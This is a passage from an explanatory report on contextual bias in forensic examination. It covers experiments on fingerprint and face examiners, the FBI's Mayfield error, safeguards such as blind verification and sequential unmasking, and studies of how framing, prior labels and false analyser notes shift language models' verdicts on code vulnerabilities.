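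Cooper and Meterko also recorded many weaknesses in the studies, which Curley and colleagues use in their criticism. Samples were often small, and some papers applied the chi-squared test to counts too low for it. Participants differed in how much they knew about the purpose of the study, and those who guess it may give the answers they think the researchers want. None of the papers explained how participants were randomly assigned to conditions. Curley and colleagues infer from this that the studies are "not proper experiments", which goes too far, because researchers can randomise properly without describing how they did it.

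Curley and colleagues also object that the tasks are artificial. Examiners in an experiment often lack their usual tools, and the paper cites decision scientists who suspect that some biases appear only in artificial settings. This is a fair criticism of many of the studies, but not of the Madrid experiment, which took place during the experts' normal work. Studies like that are hard to run because they need volunteers who agree to a covert test and whose old decisions are in an archive, which is how Dror and colleagues explain having only five participants. Researchers have mostly had to choose between realistic studies with a handful of experts and larger studies that are less like casework.

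The Madrid case suggests that the problem exists outside experiments, since several examiners confirmed the first FBI examiner's mistake. But it is a single case, and nobody can rerun it without the first examiner's verdict to see whether the others would have made the same mistake independently.

### Two experiments on faces

Two experiments from 2025 have larger samples and random assignment, but they tested members of the public.

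Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 people to act as facial examiners. In one task, each person compared a surveillance image of a robber with photographs of three men whom a facial recognition program had supposedly found. The researchers had chosen the men as lookalikes, so anyone who picked one of them was identifying an innocent person as the robber. They chose at random which man to describe as having previous convictions for similar crimes, which as having been in prison during the robbery, and which as having served in the US Coast Guard.

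Of the 84 participants who picked someone, 43 chose the man with the convictions, 22 the man in prison and 19 the man from the Coast Guard. If the case information had had no influence, each man would have been chosen about 28 times. The man in prison was chosen slightly more often than the man from the Coast Guard, even though he had a perfect alibi. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some people noticed the word "prison" and missed the dates. This is plausible, because only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two mistakes when checked on six simple statements about what they had seen.

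The convictions had less effect on how similar the faces seemed. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave the man with the convictions an average of 3.53 and the veteran 3.14, and the overall test across the three men narrowly missed significance. In a second task, with a different set of faces, each man was shown with a random "confidence score" from the program. The men with scores of 98, 90 and 84 received average similarity ratings of 4.21, 3.58 and 3.20, but participants accused all three about equally often. A suggestion can therefore affect how someone reads the evidence without changing whom they accuse. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that the tasks may have produced different results because stories have more influence than numbers, or because the race of the faces differed between the tasks.

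They argue that their results probably understate the bias in real searches, because real databases return longer lists and closer lookalikes. They may be right, but no group saw the faces without added information. The experiment therefore shows whom people accused, not whether the information made them more willing to accuse someone. Because the robber was never among the three faces, the experiment also cannot show whether the information led people to accept weaker matches or made them worse at telling faces apart.

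*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) included both true and false matches. The 195 participants each watched 36 short videos of a person walking down a corridor. After each video, they read that a "super-recogniser", someone with exceptional face recognition ability, had found a match between the video and a photograph, had found no match, or had not seen the material. Participants then saw the photograph and decided for themselves. The researchers invented the statements, and half of those that gave a verdict were correct.

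The table converts the average scores into the share of photographs that participants called a match.

| Super-recogniser's supposed verdict | Same person, called a match (hits) | Different person, called a match (false alarms) | Hits per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 83.5% | 24.5% | 3.4 |
| None given | 82.3% | 21.3% | 3.9 |
| No match | 75.5% | 16.6% | 4.5 |

Hits and false alarms rise and fall together, as they do when a decision threshold moves. In the signal detection model from the previous section, these averages give almost the same ability to tell the faces apart in all three rows. Overall accuracy also stays at about 80%, so an experimenter who reported only overall accuracy would have missed the change in hits and false alarms.

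Most of the change in responses came from the "no match" verdicts, which made participants more cautious. A false "match" raised false alarms from 21.3% to 24.5%, but the difference was not significant. This matters for the file server, where the worry is a false suggestion that something did happen. The participants may also have been reasonable to give the verdicts some weight, since they could not know that the super-recogniser was fictional and it is usually sensible to consider a more skilled person's opinion. The problem arises if someone later treats the participant's verdict and the super-recogniser's as independent.

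Participants also had to judge from memory, because the video had ended before the photograph appeared. An analyst can reread the logs, which might make a suggestion easier to resist.

### Ambiguous evidence

Both sides of the debate expect case information to have the most influence when the evidence is unclear. Stewart and Kukucka cite studies in which it affected judgments of difficult fingerprints more than easier ones, distorted or incomplete bite marks more than pristine ones, and inconclusive lie-detector charts more than conclusive ones. Dror and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students given an emotional context were more likely to see a match between fingerprints, but only if the prints were ambiguous.

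A shift in the examiner's threshold would produce this pattern. Lowering the threshold slightly turns "inconclusive" into "match" when the evidence is just short of it, but leaves the verdict unchanged when the evidence points overwhelmingly one way. If so, the graphic photographs that Albright and colleagues mention as a possible influence on fingerprint examiners would distort verdicts mainly in borderline cases.

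The evidence is mixed. Curley and colleagues showed half of their participants videos at a much lower resolution and found no significant change in the effect of the statements. On average, a false "match" lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points with the poor videos and almost not at all with the good ones, but a difference of that size could be chance. The researchers suggest that the two versions were too similar in difficulty, and participants were only about 4 points more accurate with the better videos. In the Madrid experiment, the experts had once considered the prints clear matches, so a sufficiently strong story may overturn even judgements that did not look borderline.

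The file-server records are also ambiguous. If the human findings carry over to digital forensics, a suspicion should influence the interpretation of these records much more than the interpretation of logs that show known malware copying the files.

### Whether expertise helps

There is little evidence that training and experience protect examiners from bias. Stewart and Kukucka know of only one direct comparison, in which van den Eeden and colleagues gave experienced crime scene investigators and students the same biasing information about a mock crime scene. The information influenced both groups equally, affecting what they thought of the scene and what they did there. Professional facial examiners seem to make more cautious decisions than novices, which would prevent some false accusations even if the professionals are just as easily biased.

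Curley and colleagues also found that people with better scores on a face memory test were no less affected by the statements. This is weak evidence about experts, because only one of the 195 participants scored high enough to count as a super-recogniser, and the test scores didn't predict accuracy in the experiment.

Experience can even introduce bias. In an experiment by Searston, Tangen and Eva, described in a review by Curley and colleagues, participants first judged fingerprints alongside case details and learned whether they had been right. This let them pick up a false link between the details and the correct answer, and their accuracy fell when similar details came up later. An incident responder who has just handled several thefts that began with phishing could easily pick up a similar false link.

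Forensic Resources' *Results from a black box study for digital forensic examiners* compared examiners' accuracy with their education, workplace and experience, including whether they worked full time or had testified in court. The only factor associated with better scores was completing a certification programme. This correlation doesn't show that certification improves accuracy, and accurate examiners may still be open to suggestion.

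Examiners also cannot be relied on to notice the problem themselves. Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues surveyed forensic experts, who were more likely to see bias in other disciplines than in their own, and least likely to see it in their own judgements.

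## Blind verification and controlled disclosure in forensic laboratories

Forensic laboratories have several procedures to stop a suspicion from influencing how examiners interpret evidence, but many examiners doubt they need them. Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2018) surveyed 403 experienced examiners from 21 countries for *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*. The examiners regarded their own judgements as nearly infallible. Most believed they were immune to bias or could reduce it by willpower, and fewer than half supported blind testing.

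Edmond, Towler and colleagues explain in *Thinking forensics* that willpower is a poor defence against contextual bias because context mostly influences people without their noticing. For example, identical chess pieces look black against one background and white against another, even to people who know about the illusion. Edmond and colleagues recommend keeping irrelevant information from examiners for as long as possible, though they admit this may be difficult in practice.

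### The Madrid fingerprint

The Madrid fingerprint error shows that a second examiner who knows the first one's answer can fail to catch a mistake. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reconstructed how the error happened in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

After bombs killed about 200 people on Madrid commuter trains in March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. An examiner there marked seven points where a ridge ends or splits, and ran a computer search for similar prints. Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, was fourth on the resulting list of 20 candidates.

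The examiner didn't know Mayfield's name when he decided that the prints matched. He was influenced by Mayfield's print itself. As many as ten of its features resembled those in the Madrid print, which is extremely unusual for two different people, and the examiner then began to see other similarities that weren't there. He changed his reading of five of the seven features he had marked, each time bringing them closer to Mayfield's print. The true source's print later showed that four of those five original readings had been right. He also added five features that didn't exist on the true source's finger, which raised the number of matching points from 10 to 15.

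FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every identification. The verifier, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience, knew that a colleague had already declared a match, and he agreed. The head of the unit also agreed, and later said that his high regard for the other two had biased his review. Two more examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but both stopped for lack of time.

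On 13 April the Spanish police reported that Mayfield's prints didn't match. Two days later the FBI laboratory repeated that it was "absolutely confident", without first finding out why the Spanish disagreed. By then the examiners had learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. One of them admitted that the laboratory might have looked again more sceptically if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American washing-machine advertisements.

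Mayfield spent two weeks in custody after the FBI arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May an independent court-appointed expert also confirmed the match, and the same day the Spanish police named the true source, an Algerian man called Ouhnane Daoud.

The Inspector General found too little evidence to conclude that the verification procedure had biased the verifier, who had left no notes and declined to be interviewed. The Inspector General also gave weight to the fact that the court's expert made the same mistake, though he had no reason to fear contradicting an FBI colleague. But the expert knew the FBI's answer while he was examining the prints, which weakens this second argument. In a later presentation, he described the point at which "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". The other two people who confirmed the match also knew which conclusion they were checking.

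However, examiners who know an earlier conclusion can still disagree with it. The Spanish police knew it and rejected it, though they had context of their own, since their other suspects were Moroccans living locally and an American seemed out of place. Because the two men's prints were so alike, a blind verifier might have made the same mistake.

### Verifiers who don't know the answer

In the file server example, a verdict of "theft" in response to a neutral question had a likelihood ratio of about 4.3, which raised the probability of theft from 10% to 32%. If a second, equally accurate reader reached the same verdict independently, the ratios would multiply to 18.6 and the probability would rise to 67%. If the second reader merely repeated the first reader's verdict, the probability would stay at 32%, even though both had signed off. Real verifiers fall somewhere between these two cases,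 because even blind ones look at the same evidence, and an unusually misleading print or log can fool both readers.

The same office's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), describes the blind verification that the FBI introduced after the Mayfield case:

1. The first examiner completes the examination and records a conclusion.
2. A supervisor chooses the verifier from a different team, so that the verifier is less likely to have overheard anything about the case.
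3. The verifier receives an unmarked photograph of the crime-scene print and photographs of the known prints. The package leaves out the first conclusion and the computer's search screen, which would reveal that the computer had proposed a match.
4. The verifier carries out a full examination and documents it separately.
5. If the two disagree, they exchange their notes and discuss them. A dispute they can't settle goes to the unit chief, who brings in a third examiner, and then higher if necessary. Any identification that comes out of a dispute needs a further blind verification.

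The laboratory uses blind verification mainly for cases that rest on a single print, where it considers the risk of a false match highest. In an ordinary verification, the second examiner still knows the first examiner's conclusion. The laboratory also sends some exclusions and inconclusive results to blind verifiers, because a verifier who received only matches would know what the first examiner had concluded. The Inspector General had wanted the laboratory to include decoys, pairs of prints that don't match, but staff found convincing ones difficult and slow to make.

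The fifth step is a weak point because two examiners who discuss their conclusions are no longer blind, and one may persuade the other. The Inspector General had suggested that new examiners start over. The FBI kept the discussions but now requires a written record of every disagreement, including those the two examiners settle themselves.

Little direct evidence shows that blind verifiers catch more errors than informed ones. After the Mayfield case, FBI examiners blindly re-examined 174 earlier identifications that each rested on a single print found by computer search, and they confirmed all of them. If 2% had been wrong and blind verification caught every error, the chance of finding none would have been about 3%, so such mistakes were probably rare. But if the 174 contained no errors, the re-examination couldn't test whether blind verifiers catch them.

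Verification can also work when the verifier knows the first examiner's conclusion. Crime Scene Investigator Network's *How Reliable Are Latent Fingerprint Examiners?* describes an experiment in which examiners received a crime-scene print along with the source a colleague had named, and could agree, disagree or call it inconclusive. They rejected every false identification. Among the 109 American examiners who took part, verification reduced the rate of false identifications from 3.0% to zero and the rate of false exclusions from 7.5% to 2.9%. However, participants in a study of error rates have good reason to expect errors. At the FBI before 2006, the unit chief had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had completed thousands of identifications since he took over in 2001. This may be because the first examiners were very careful or because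 the verifiers rarely objected.

By 2011 every examiner interviewed for the follow-up had been involved in at least a few disagreements, and they said they couldn't guess the first conclusion from a blind package. This is encouraging, but the laboratory had also changed its training, its documentation and how it chose verifiers in the same period, so blinding may not be the cause.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the suspect

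Blind verification happens after the first examiner may already have made a mistake, while linear sequential unmasking is meant to prevent that mistake. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains, the examiner first studies only the trace from the crime scene and records its distinctive features before seeing the suspect's sample. After that, the procedure restricts which features the examiner may change and requires the examiner to document every change.

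The FBI adopted a version of this. Examiners now mark the features of a crime-scene print on one photograph before they look at any known print. If they notice another feature during the comparison, they mark it on a second photograph, so the first remains a record of what they saw before the comparison. The Inspector General also wanted examiners to give less weight to features they found only after seeing the suspect's print. The FBI didn't make that a rule, but its training materials advise caution about such features.

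In the Mayfield case, the original seven marks were preserved only because the computer search had required them. The examiner told investigators that he routinely ignored such marks when comparing prints. If the verifier had received the original marks with a list of the five changes, he would at least have had something specific to question.

The expanded version of the method covers all the information in a case, including information that the examiner needs. The examiner starts with the evidence itself, then moves on to the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives these three criteria for ordering the information. A pathologist, for example, would examine the body before learning anything else about the death. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, extends the idea to detectives, who should watch the camera recordings before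 reading eyewitness accounts.

For the file server, a sensible order of disclosure might be the logs, then the backup schedule, then last week's phishing messages and finally, if at all, the security manager's opinion. The criteria for choosing the order can conflict. The phishing messages are relevant to whether there was an attack, but they could also make every log line look more suspicious.

Controlled disclosure is for people whose reading of one item depends on what they have already seen. The order of the evidence wouldn't matter to someone who applied Bayes' rule perfectly, because likelihood ratios give the same product in any order. The method also helps prevent double counting. If the analyst's first recorded judgement covers only the logs, a manager can add the phishing messages later without counting them twice.

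Support for sequential unmasking comes mostly from this kind of reasoning and from cases like Mayfield's. In that case, the first reading was better than the revised one for four of the five changed features, but this is only one examiner and one print. The first reading of the fifth feature was wrong, and a strict limit on revisions would preserve such mistakes. A proper trial would give two groups of examiners the same material, one in sequence and the other all at once, and count both false matches and missed ones.

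### Deciding what the examiner may know

Another approach is to divide the work between a case manager and an examiner. The case manager reads the whole file and deals with the police, then passes on only what is task-relevant in Thompson's sense, such as the kind of surface a fingerprint came from. The examiner records a conclusion without hearing about any confession or the suspect's past. The examiner can ask for missing information, and the case manager decides whether to release it and keeps a record. According to *Science serving justice*, Camilleri and colleagues developed and introduced a tool that assesses the risk of bias and can remove irrelevant information from a case.

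The rationale for controlled disclosure is that a fact examiners never learn can't influence them. Experiments on contextual bias support it indirectly, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The case for the procedure doesn't rest on direct evidence, which would require comparing error rates with and without a case manager.

A case manager can also make mistakes, for instance by withholding the backup schedule because it looks like background information. This safeguard would not have prevented the original Mayfield error, because the first examiner knew nothing about Mayfield's life. It might have helped in April, when the laboratory had to decide how seriously to take the Spanish objection.

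### Line-ups and written alternatives

When the police send a laboratory a trace and only one suspect's sample, the examiner can infer which answer they expect. In an evidence line-up, the examiner receives the suspect's sample along with several from people who cannot be the source, and isn't told which is the suspect's. The person who assembles the line-up does know. If the suspect is innocent and the examiner guesses among five equally plausible samples, the examiner has a four in five chance of choosing someone known to be innocent, which the laboratory will recognise as a mistake.

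The evidence for line-ups is mostly indirect and comes from the few studies in Cooper and Meterko's review that looked at how examiners receive comparison samples. Using several samples is also not enough if something singles one out, as the supposed convictions did in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment with three faces.

A list of candidates from a database is also a poor substitute for a line-up. The FBI's computer selected all 20 candidates because their prints resembled the one from Madrid, and none was included as a known innocent. One fingerprint expert told the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 false identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one involved candidates from computer searches.

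A digital version of a line-up might mix the suspicious night's logs with logs from several ordinary nights and remove the dates. If the examiner also found "exfiltration" on three of the ordinary nights, the same finding for the suspicious night would be weak evidence.

An easier safeguard is to write down rival explanations before examining the evidence. For the file server, the analyst would write "theft" and "off-site backup", note what traces each should have left, and then ask how probable each artefact is under both. This supplies the probability under the rival explanation, which the likelihood ratio needs and a leading question leaves out. Edmond and colleagues point to research on doctors, who tend to look for evidence that confirms a diagnosis instead of forming and investigating alternatives. That research shows only that the problem exists, not that listing alternatives solves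 it. An examiner can write down the backup explanation and still never look for the backup log, so the list works best if someone else checks what the examiner did about each entry.

### Tests disguised as casework

Blind proficiency tests measure errors instead of preventing them. Quality staff make up a case with a known answer and send it through the laboratory like any other, so the examiner believes it is real. The staff then compare the reported conclusion with that answer.

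The disguise matters because people who know they are being tested may work differently. Albright and colleagues argue that decision thresholds in ordinary validation studies may differ significantly from those in casework, which would make those studies' accuracy figures an unreliable guide to real cases.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, one of the largest crime laboratories in the United States, runs disguised tests, which many practitioners considered impractical or impossible. Its director, Peter Stout, describes real evidence as likely to be "decayed, smelly, sticky, foul and unusual", which makes it hard to fake. Digital evidence is also hard to fake, because a convincing computer would need months of believable emails, updates and browsing.

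Such tests could also answer some of the open questions about the other safeguards. A laboratory could run them before and after hiring case managers to see whether its error rate fell. It would need many test cases to detect a change if errors occur in only a few cases per hundred.

### Why digital evidence is hard to blind

Most of these procedures were designed for comparisons. Someone can photograph a fingerprint and hand it over without describing the crime, but a digital examiner may receive a whole computer and have to find the evidence first.

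Examiners need to know the purpose of that search, because one looking for leaked documents will open different files from one looking for an intruder, and one who knows nothing about the case would have to read everything. A case manager would therefore have to disclose much more to the examiner, since a fact that is irrelevant to interpreting the logs, such as last week's phishing, may still be needed to decide where to look. Withholding it might even make the search less thorough, if Sunde and Dror's result for the weak hint of guilt was not due to chance.

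The other difficulty is that the case information is often in the data. The administrator's mailbox may contain the phishing message and also an email from the security manager calling the administrator careless, or a chat in which colleagues have already decided who did it. A case manager can't remove the email or the chat without reading it first, and removing it might destroy evidence, so anyone who examines the mailbox will learn what other people suspect.

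Physical crime scenes present a similar problem. Dror and Kukucka argue that investigators should form an impression of the scene before hearing anything about the case, but *Decision-making at the crime scene* finds it unclear how this could work in practice. Dutch forensic team leaders acknowledged that it is hard to keep an open mind once somebody has labelled an incident a particular type of crime, yet they still relied on investigators' objectivity.

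One possible compromise is to separate searching from interpreting. An analyst who knows the suspicion would collect the file server's login record, the archive's details and the network traffic. A second analyst would receive them without the ticket title or the night-shift note, and would record what they show and which explanations fit. Only then would the second analyst learn about the phishing. This keeps the suspicion from influencing the interpretation, but it could still influence which evidence is collected. If the first analyst never collected the backup log, the second would not see the best evidence against the suspicion.

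A reviewer therefore has to check the search as well as the conclusion. Horsman and Sunde propose seven levels of peer review for digital forensics, from administrative checks to a complete re-examination of the evidence. Only the more demanding levels could reveal a trace that the first examiner missed. They also propose review and advice at successive phases of an investigation, so that a colleague can question the plan before the search begins. These proposals have a sensible rationale, but the higher levels of review would take a lot of time.

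In a laboratory, "peer review" can mean different levels of checking, and not every level covers the examiner's conclusion. The FBI's report on Mayfield passed a peer review in March 2004, when another unit chief confirmed that it was properly formatted and contained the required information. The Inspector General found that the unit chief did not evaluate whether the prints matched as part of this review.

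ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires them to identify and reduce risks to their impartiality. Many digital forensic units seek accreditation under it, but it leaves them to decide which facts of a case an examiner may know and when. *Decision-making at the crime scene* found no current guidelines on what investigators should hear before they start examining a scene. It recommends passing on information in neutral terms and keeping a systematic record of what investigators learn before and during the examination. A company could keep such a record for the file server with little effort by saving the ticket title, the night-shift note and the times the analyst read them in the same place as the final report.

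## Experiments on models given the same evidence with different suggestions

Language models are much easier to test for bias than fingerprint examiners are. An experimenter can give a model the same evidence in hundreds of separate conversations, each with a different suggestion, and no information carries over between them. As psychologists do with examiners, the experimenter keeps the evidence fixed, changes only the words around it, and checks whether the verdicts change more than they do when the same question is repeated.

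The comparison also needs a neutral question and some cases in which the suggestion is false. The in-depth investigations in Jajodia and colleagues' SIABENCH test all involve real attacks, so they can't show how often a suspicion leads a model to report an attack that never happened.

A useful measure is the harmful flip rate, the share of a model's correct verdicts that become wrong when the experimenter adds a misleading suggestion. In the earlier illustration with 100 harmless transfers, the model cleared 84 after a neutral question and 69 after a leading one, a drop of 15. If no other verdicts changed, the harmful flip rate is 15/84, or about 18%.

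*Why LLMs Give In* (2026), which covers 1.2 million trials on medical questions, uses two definitions of sycophancy. If the user's false claim comes after the model's first answer, the study counts only reversals of correct answers. If the claim comes with the question, the study counts any wrong answer that matches it, which can include mistakes the model would have made without the claim.

### Flaws in code and traces of an intrusion

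In the closest security experiments, a model reads a function, a short section of a program that does one job, and decides whether it contains a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. As in the file-server case, the evidence is technical, and both missed problems and false alarms cause harm.

However, a vulnerability is in the code itself, and the model usually has most of the relevant code. Logs contain only traces of an attack, so rereading the three artefacts on the file server would not settle whether there was a theft. Logs can also be much longer than the code. In one of the experiments below, most of the functions had at most 150 lines, while a three-minute recording of one machine in AuditBench, the log-reading test by Anand and colleagues, has almost 1.8 million lines.

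When programmers repair a flaw, they also give experimenters two nearly identical versions of the code, one of which is known to be flawed. Logs rarely come in such pairs. A forensic equivalent would be two sets of logs that show the same transfer, made by a thief in one case and by backup software in the other.

AuditBench contains both attacks and harmless activity, so it could be used to test directly whether an analyst's suspicion sways a model. Anand and colleagues compared different prompt designs but did not vary the suspicion. A change that helped one model sometimes hurt another on the same logs, so wording affects results on logs too.

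### Eight models and the same code

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their main evidence was 435 flawed C and C++ functions and their 435 repaired versions. They found broadly similar effects using 970 flawed functions in Python and 1,242 in Java, without repaired versions.

Each model received a neutral request to say whether the code was safe or vulnerable. It also received the same code with reassuring or alarming words of three kinds:

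- **Framing.** One pair of prompts mentioned either the benefit of recognising safe code or the damage from missing a flaw. Another asked the model either to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines or to identify potential violations.
- **A prior verdict.** The prompt stated that an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE", or that the code had passed or failed a security check.
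- **The author's reputation.** The supposed author was a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer, or else a long-standing or first-time contributor.

Average susceptibility was 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for a prior verdict and 18.4% for reputation. Susceptibility here is the difference in hits between the reassuring and alarming versions, divided by the hits with the neutral question, not the share of verdicts that changed. For example, if a model finds 60 of 100 flaws with the neutral question, 50 with the reassuring version and 70 with the alarming one, its susceptibility is 20/60, or 33%.

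All eight models reported more flaws with the alarming framing, in all three languages. The other two effects were less consistent. GPT 5.2 found 81% of the flaws when the prompt said that an analysis had marked the code "VULNERABLE", compared with 90% for the neutral question. Claude's average hardly changed with the author's reputation, but Claude missed 12 flaws only when the supposed author was the engineer and 15 others only when it was the junior developer. Some of these changes may be chance, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

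Shahriar and colleagues left out a user's stated belief because it isn't typical of automated code review, so their experiment doesn't measure how a model responds when an analyst writes "I think this was theft". The prior verdict they used is closer to a detector's label on a ticket, and their framing is closer to a leading question.

### Whether the models became less accurate or just more suspicious

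The table shows how a prior verdict affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the C and C++ functions.

| Supposed prior verdict | Flawed functions called vulnerable (hits) | Repaired functions called vulnerable (false alarms) | Hits per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "SAFE" | 61.1% | 51.3% | 1.19 |
| None given | 73.1% | 63.4% | 1.15 |
| "VULNERABLE" | 89.2% | 83.7% | 1.07 |

The label "VULNERABLE" led Claude to find another 16% of the flaws, but also to wrongly flag another 20% of the repaired functions. Across all the models and prompts, each extra percentage point of hits came with about one extra point of false alarms. Precision, the share of "vulnerable" verdicts that were correct, barely changed. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the suggestions moved the models' decision thresholds without improving their ability to tell flawed code from repaired code.

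This is convincing evidence that alarming words don't improve discrimination. It is weaker evidence that suggestions leave discrimination intact, because the models could barely tell flawed functions from sound ones even with the neutral question. Half of the functions were flawed, so random guessing would give a precision of 50%, and the eight models scored between 49% and 54%. Models can do much better on some forensic tasks, and a suggestion could reduce discrimination more on those. For example, Anand and colleagues found that several models could identify data exfiltration in logs, with many hits and few false alarms.

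Models sometimes reached a correct verdict for the wrong reason. GPT 5.2 called nine flawed functions vulnerable when told the security engineer had written them, but safe under the neutral prompt and when told a junior developer had written them. It identified the actual flaw in only two of the nine and was partly right about two more. One function could crash on a file with duplicate attribute names, but GPT 5.2 reported a nonexistent memory problem. Similarly, a model could be right that someone stole data from the file server but wrong about how they got in.

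It is harder to judge how much of the shift was a mistake. A label from a competent scanner is evidence, and someone who applied Bayes' rule perfectly would flag more code of both kinds after seeing it. Because the label raises the prior probability, false alarms would rise even for a careful reader, although Shahriar and colleagues argue that they shouldn't have risen if the models had used the label only as a reason to look more closely. The remaining danger is that someone later adds the scanner's verdict to the model's and counts the same evidence twice.

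The framing results are better evidence of bias because the framing contains no information about the particular function. Telling the models that correctly identifying safe code avoids delays reduced the share of flaws they found in C and C++ code by an average of 25 percentage points. Llama 3.3's share fell from 52% to 11%. Telling the models about the damage from a missed flaw barely changed the average. Perhaps their answers already reflected the seriousness of missed flaws but not the harm from delays.

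Asking for violations instead of compliance raised hits by about 20 points. Asking for violations is the nearest equivalent to asking "how did the theft happen?" However, code can violate a guideline without being exploitable, so some of the extra "vulnerable" verdicts may have been reasonable answers to a broader question.

The suggestions generally had more influence when the flaw was hard to see. The author's reputation caused an average shift of 17 points for flaws that require following the program's logic and 9 points for those with a recognisable pattern. This resembles the finding that case information mostly affects examiners when the evidence is ambiguous. However, the sentence about avoiding delays suppressed reports of obvious and subtle flaws almost equally.

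### True and false notes about the same operation

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, used specific claims that, unlike a bare label, the model could check against the code. They wrote a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, to list each risky operation in a function, the checks that protect it and any missing checks. They then falsified some of the analyser's notes.

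False notes about a flawed function were reassuring. For example, one might state that line 12 checks that a number isn't negative when it doesn't. False notes about a repaired function raised an alarm, typically by stating that a check was missing when it was there. Liu and Gao compared each false note with a true note about the same operation, so the difference in verdicts reflects whether the note was true, not just whether there was a note.

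The full study covers 916 pairs of functions, 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits. The model deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. Four of the seven models that Liu and Gao added later also did significantly worse with false assurances, by 13 to 19 points.

False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy for any configuration. Deepseek-chat cleared 79% of the repaired functions when they came with false alarms and 67% when they came with true notes. In its written reasoning, it typically examined the operation in question, found the check that the note said was missing, and dismissed the alarm. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When it accepted an assurance, it often repeated the note as fact and moved on.

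A possible objection is that assurances are harder to refute, because the model can refute an alarm by finding a check that exists, but to refute an assurance it has to establish that there isn't one. Liu and Gao tested this by asking deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually spot both when told to look. But its scepticism about alarms was partly indiscriminate, since it also refuted 45% of the true concerns, compared with 2% of the true assurances.

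The comparisons for individual models are small, with at most 83 flawed and 67 repaired functions. Deepseek-chat's 11-point drop reflects ten flawed functions it no longer identified and one it newly identified. On a fresh sample, its drop was 6 points and not significant. Qwen-plus seemed unaffected at first, then lost 11 points on the fresh sample. The general asymmetry is better supported than any one model's figure. Liu and Gao wrote down their prediction before running the seven additional models, and six followed false assurances more than false alarms. The seventh, kimi-k2.6, called nearly everything vulnerable, so its answers had little room to shift in either direction.

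Giving deepseek-chat all the analyser's correct notes raised its accuracy by only about 2 points, which could be due to chance. A model can therefore be vulnerable to false information from a tool even if accurate information barely helps it.

### A false "attack" and a false "benign"

The two code experiments seem to give conflicting results on false alarms. In Shahriar and colleagues' study, the label "VULNERABLE" made most models flag more repaired functions as vulnerable, while Liu and Gao's false alarms often had the opposite effect. The most likely reason is that Liu and Gao's alarms named an operation that the model could inspect. Liu and Gao also asked their models to reason step by step, whereas Shahriar and colleagues allowed only a verdict and an explanation of up to ten words.

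Liu and Gao's results suggest that a false benign explanation could be especially dangerous in the file server case. A note such as "the 02:47 transfer was the nightly backup" gives the model a reason to stop examining the transfer, so a real theft would go unnoticed. A false but specific claim of an attack at least draws attention to the records that could refute it.

However, the model needs access to those records. In Liu and Gao's experiment, the check that refuted a false alarm about a repaired function was in the code the model was reading. On the file server, the equivalent is the backup software's log, which an analyst convinced of a theft may not have supplied. The model might then look for an innocent explanation, find none and treat that as confirmation of the theft. False accusations could therefore do more harm in forensics than they did in the experiment.

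The wording of the accusation probably matters too. "An attacker stole data last night" is closer to a bare label, while "no backup was scheduled last night" is a claim that the model can look up. An accusation can also work like an assurance. If the analyst writes "we've already ruled out the backup", the sentence points toward theft but discourages the model from looking for the backup log. In Liu and Gao's notes, the claims that discouraged further checking were the same ones that called the code safe, so their experiment can't show which property made the models accept them. If it was the discouragement, an analyst's statements about what has been ruled out may be more harmful than the accusation itself.

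How plausible the suggestion is may also matter. Liu and Gao cite an earlier test, ClashEval, in which models given incorrect documents adopted the error over their own correct answer more than 60% of the time, though less often when the error was implausible. An analyst's suspicion is usually plausible, so models may be more likely to adopt it. But Liu and Gao also cite a study by Thornton in which misleading comments in code had no significant effect on leading models. That study used only 100 samples, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

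### Questions that name an answer

The wording of a question can also suggest an answer, even when the analyst states no opinion and attaches no label. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Framing QA* with 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and robotics. In one legal case, a customer wants to know how to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed. The correct category is "courts". A neutral question offers all the categories, while a misleading one asks, "Is this a consumer question?"

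They gave the written cases to nine open models. The models' average accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 55–62% with neutral wording, 70–90% when the question favoured the correct answer, and 48–62% when it favoured a wrong one. Larger models were much less affected. When the question named an answer, the smallest Llama model in the study was right 84% of the time if that answer was correct and 34% if it was wrong. The largest Llama model was right 67% and 61% of the time, respectively. If this trend continues, the effect could be small in today's leading models, but the study tested none of them.

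Accuracy depended heavily on where the suggestion appeared. Kim and colleagues sometimes kept the question neutral but added a fact from the case that seemed to support a wrong answer. Accuracy was then 67–85%, compared with 28–61% when the question named the wrong answer. The models also did better with these misleading facts than with no added fact, so the formats may have differed in difficulty. Still, it may be safer to tell a model about last week's phishing and ask what explains the logs than to ask whether the logs show a theft.

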